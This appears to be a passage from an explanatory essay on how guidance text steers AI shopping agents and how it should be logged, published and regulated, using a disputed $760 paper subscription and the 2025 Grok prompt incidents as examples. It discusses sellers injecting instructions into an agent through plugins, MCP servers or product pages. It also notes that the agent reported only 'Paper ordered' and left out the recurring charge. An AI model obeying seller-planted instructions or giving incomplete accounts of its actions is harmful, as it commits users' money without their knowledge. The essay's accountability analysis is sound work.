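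The manager saw only the agent's final message, and Marlow saw only an order. Asking the model won't help, because it retains nothing from the session and any answer it gave would be a guess. Only whoever ran the program that assembled the prompt can answer, and only if that program kept a record.

### What the record should contain

| Entry | For the paper order | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
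| Exact text, or its hash | "For the lowest price, choose 'Subscribe and save'." | What the agent read |
| Version | 14, in use since August 20 | Which other orders the line could have affected |
| Author | A person, company or account | Who can explain the line |
| Approver | A named person | Whether anyone accepted it, and who |
| Trigger | The address matched marlow.example | Why the text loaded |
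| Place in the prompt | System prompt | How much authority the text had |
| Model and agent program | The exact version of each | Whether anyone can repeat the run |
| Time | September 3, 10:42 | Which version was live |
| Actions that followed | Selected the subscription, clicked "Place order", reported "Paper ordered" | What the agent did and what it told the user |

A hash takes up less space than the guidance text, but nobody can recover the text from it. An investigator can use it only to confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, so the deployer should keep one copy of every version and put the hash in each session's log. If an agent wrote a line of guidance, the author entry should identify the run it came from and the person who accepted it.

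Even a complete record doesn't prove that the line caused the purchase. Marlow's page may select the subscription by default, and the agent may have left it selected. To find out, the deployer can repeat the task with and without the line, using the same model and a copy of the page as it was in September. Screenshots in the record make this easier. If the developer has since retired the model, the cause may remain uncertain.

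Screenshots of a checkout page can contain names, addresses and parts of card numbers, so the deployer should limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them. That date should be after the user's deadline for disputing the charge.

### The same purchase under four authors

If the line was part of the model developer's built-in guidance for popular sites, the manager's employer never saw it. The employer could ask the developer when the line was in use, whether anyone tested it on one-off orders, and how many other customers now have subscriptions they didn't want. Only the developer can answer the last question, which may matter far more than the $760. If the developer keeps the guidance on its servers, the software's version number won't identify which text was in use. If the developer overwrote the September text, nobody can tell whether the guidance caused the purchase or the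 model would have chosen the subscription without it.

The employer's own purchasing team might have written the line instead. The team would then have to explain why an agent can commit the company to repeated payments. It may have had a good reason, since most offices need paper every month. But if the archive has the text the agent read and doesn't show who approved it, the company can't tell whether purchasing agreed to the line or one employee added it without asking.

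Marlow could also have supplied the line, in a plugin or through an MCP server. It would then have to explain its motive as well as the mistake, because it earns more from subscriptions. The employer would have to explain why it let a seller instruct the agent. The facts are hardest to settle if an MCP server sent the text at the start of each session, because an employer that kept no copy can't disprove a claim by Marlow that September's text recommended a single order. If the same words were on Marlow's product page, the question would be why the agent treated them as instructions, which it shouldn't have done. The entry for the text's place in the prompt shows which of the two cases occurred.

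A volunteer who posted the guide in a public catalog may simply have wanted paper every month. The employer can ask for a correction, but it can't reasonably expect a refund from someone it knows only by username. It can ask the catalog's operator what checks it made, and it should ask its own staff why they used a stranger's text for a task that spends money. If the agent downloads the newest version for each task and the catalog deletes old ones, the September text is lost unless the agent's program saved a copy.

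The company that ran the agent always bears some responsibility, whoever wrote the guidance, because it could have made the agent ask before agreeing to a recurring charge. How much each party must pay depends on contracts and local law, so nobody can work it out from the record alone.

### The change to Grok's prompt

The Grok incident of May 2025 shows why the author and approver entries matter. It involved a chatbot's general prompt, not guidance for operating a site, but anyone investigating a bad line of guidance would also ask who wrote it and who approved it.

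At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt for the version of xAI's Grok chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. The Decoder (2025) reports that the change caused Grok to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorized. According to Neowin (2025), xAI said that the change had circumvented its code review for prompts but did not say who had made it.

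xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the company's promises after the second incident. xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub so that people could comment on every alteration, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

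The published prompts soon proved incomplete. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and the official retrospective blamed prompt text that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison found that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, so what it published could differ from what the model received. Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

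### What companies publish

Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) reports that in August 2024 Anthropic began logging changes to the default prompts of its website and mobile apps. Anthropic started earlier than xAI, although Neowin described xAI as the first frontier AI company to make such prompts public.

The current collection is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats without web search. It keeps the other versions private, including those for chats with web search. The page doesn't mention guidance for individual sites, so someone couldn't use it to find out what Claude in Chrome had read about Marlow. The public knows about that extension's domain-specific skills mainly because an outsider read its source code.

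*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) compared several companies in March. xAI had provided system prompts for Grok 4's chat assistant, its assistant on X and its developer API. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not provided theirs. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and has released the site tips from its 2025 benchmark test, but users cannot learn from either which site guidance its products contain today.

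### What EU rules cover

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with parts of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign the Code to report on each model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. The report must include "the system prompt" and goes to the EU's AI Office without redactions, except any that national security laws require. The public may see only a summary.

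The Code doesn't specify which system prompt it means, although one model can have several. Chan argues that developers should submit the prompts for all of their own products that use the model. Chan says the report is meant to let the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risks, and a single prompt could mislead the office. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt contained an instruction about partisan political questions that its API prompt lacked. Chan thinks the Code probably doesn't cover prompts written by other companies that build on the model, because the model's developer can't foresee them.

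App-specific guidance fits this requirement poorly. The Code defines a system prompt as text that the model receives "before a user interaction begins", but a guide that loads when the agent reaches Marlow's site arrives after that. A developer's built-in guide comes closer to fitting the definition if the program adds it to the system prompt at the start. The AI Office might also obtain the developer's guide by asking how the model is integrated into the developer's products, which Chan says the Code allows. It probably couldn't obtain a guide written by the employer, Marlow or a volunteer.

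The update schedule is another obstacle. Developers have to update the report when the model's use changes materially, and usually every six months for their most capable models. A site guide could change many times between updates without affecting systemic risk.

The Code's rules on serious incidents come closer to the record in the table. Developers that sign the Code must document the chain of events and the inputs that contributed to the model's output, and keep the documentation for at least five years. If an agent following a site guide seriously disrupted a power grid, the guide would be among those inputs. The rules wouldn't cover an unwanted $760 order of paper, because that isn't a serious incident.

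The AI Act divides duties between a "provider", which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses the system in its work. A company that sells a browser agent under its own name is therefore a provider, even if it bought the model from someone else. The office manager's employer is a deployer. For systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must build in automatic logging. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

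These duties don't mention site guidance, though a good log would capture it. An agent that orders paper is unlikely to be high-risk in any case. But if the employer wrote a guide that had the same agent reject applicants on a recruitment site, the employer could turn a general tool into a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require them to disclose the system's instructions.

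### What US agencies can ask for

Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directs officials to let vendors disclose ideological judgments by sharing the system prompt, evaluations or other documents and, where practicable, to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

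The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lists what federal agencies must request from every vendor, such as an acceptable use policy and a way to report bad outputs. But system prompts are on a second list, which an agency may use if it needs more assurance. That list also covers prompts added by a vendor that didn't develop the model, so it could include some guidance written by a reseller. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

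The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns this into a contract clause. If the government asks, the contractor must provide enough information to describe the system prompts that "materially affect model behavior". Because a description needn't include the text, a contractor could accurately describe "instructions for purchasing" without revealing the line about subscriptions. The contractor must also give advance notice of certain changes, but the clause doesn't list system prompts among them. The clause's requirement that the government be able to log and audit interactions may be more useful, provided the logs include the prompt.

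Both documents focus on factual accuracy and political neutrality, and the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to keep any extra requests directly relevant to those aims. Guidance that made a research agent skip one party's websites would be relevant, but a preference for monthly paper deliveries probably wouldn't be. In June 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a further clause whose documentation duties exempt trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A vendor might claim that exemption for a guide that was expensive to test.

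All of this applies only to government purchases. A private company that wants to see a vendor's site guidance has to negotiate for it.

### Should companies publish site guidance?

Publication lets outsiders find problems that insiders missed or preferred not to mention. Willison could notice the missing line, and Chan could compare Grok's prompts, only because xAI had published prompts to check. Any Marlow customer could see that "Subscribe and save" commits the buyer to more than one delivery. Publication may also help users trust the agent. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI says it leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. That trust is justified only if the agent actually uses the published text.

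Publishing a guide that took weeks to test could save a competitor those weeks, but secrecy offers limited protection. Outsiders already extract system prompts and post them, and a copied guide goes out of date unless the competitor keeps testing it. A short delay in publishing would preserve some of the vendor's advantage. If the vendor published each version a month late, the office manager could still have looked up September's text in November.

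Publication could also help attackers. Someone who learned from the Penfold guide that claims over $500 need an approval number could submit a false claim for $499. But employees already know the limit, and a control that works only while it is secret is weak. The risk is greater for internal addresses and details of what makes the agent stop. The deployer can remove these from the public copy, as long as it marks each removal.

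Frequent changes are mostly a practical problem. A published guide may be out of date within hours, but automatic publication solves this. Two users may also have different versions on the same day if the vendor is running an experiment, so the agent's program can show each user the text from their own session.

The dispute is easier to resolve line by line. Competitors mainly want the tested directions, while users most need to see the permissions and preferences, which affect what the agent does with their money. A vendor could publish its permissions, prohibitions and preferences and keep most of its directions private. Someone would have to check for directions that contain a preference, such as the hotel's line about the "Flexible rate" tab. A guide that only employees use would need to be shown only to those employees.

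### Auditors, notices and receipts

A vendor that won't publish its guidance could let an independent auditor read it. The leading labs have recently accepted this principle for other kinds of information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic argues that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so evaluators should examine it and report their conclusions, an argument that would also work for site guidance.

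However, the outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have other work. METR's access is for risk assessments, and its November report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes evaluations of model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems by four organizations. One of them, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviors such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. An assessor might come across a biased product prompt during this work, but looking for one is not among the stated purposes.

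Confidential access also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't fully check them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. An audit of site guidance could be much narrower. The auditor would need the version archive and session logs, and should choose which sessions to examine.

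Notifying the user takes less work than an audit. A notice that Marlow wrote some of the agent's instructions would give the manager a reason to check the order, especially if it appeared before the payment. A general notice such as "Guidance is active" would appear on almost every site and soon become meaningless.

The agent's program can also put the guide's hash on the user's receipt. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but it prevents the deployer from producing a more innocent version during a dispute, because the hashes wouldn't match. The user still depends on the deployer to keep the original and release it. A receipt for the paper order might read:

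> The agent ordered 10 boxes of paper for $380, **repeating every month until you cancel**. It used version 14 of the Marlow guide, which Marlow wrote and Purchasing approved. Guide reference: 9f3c71e2.

The words in bold would probably have led the manager to cancel in September.
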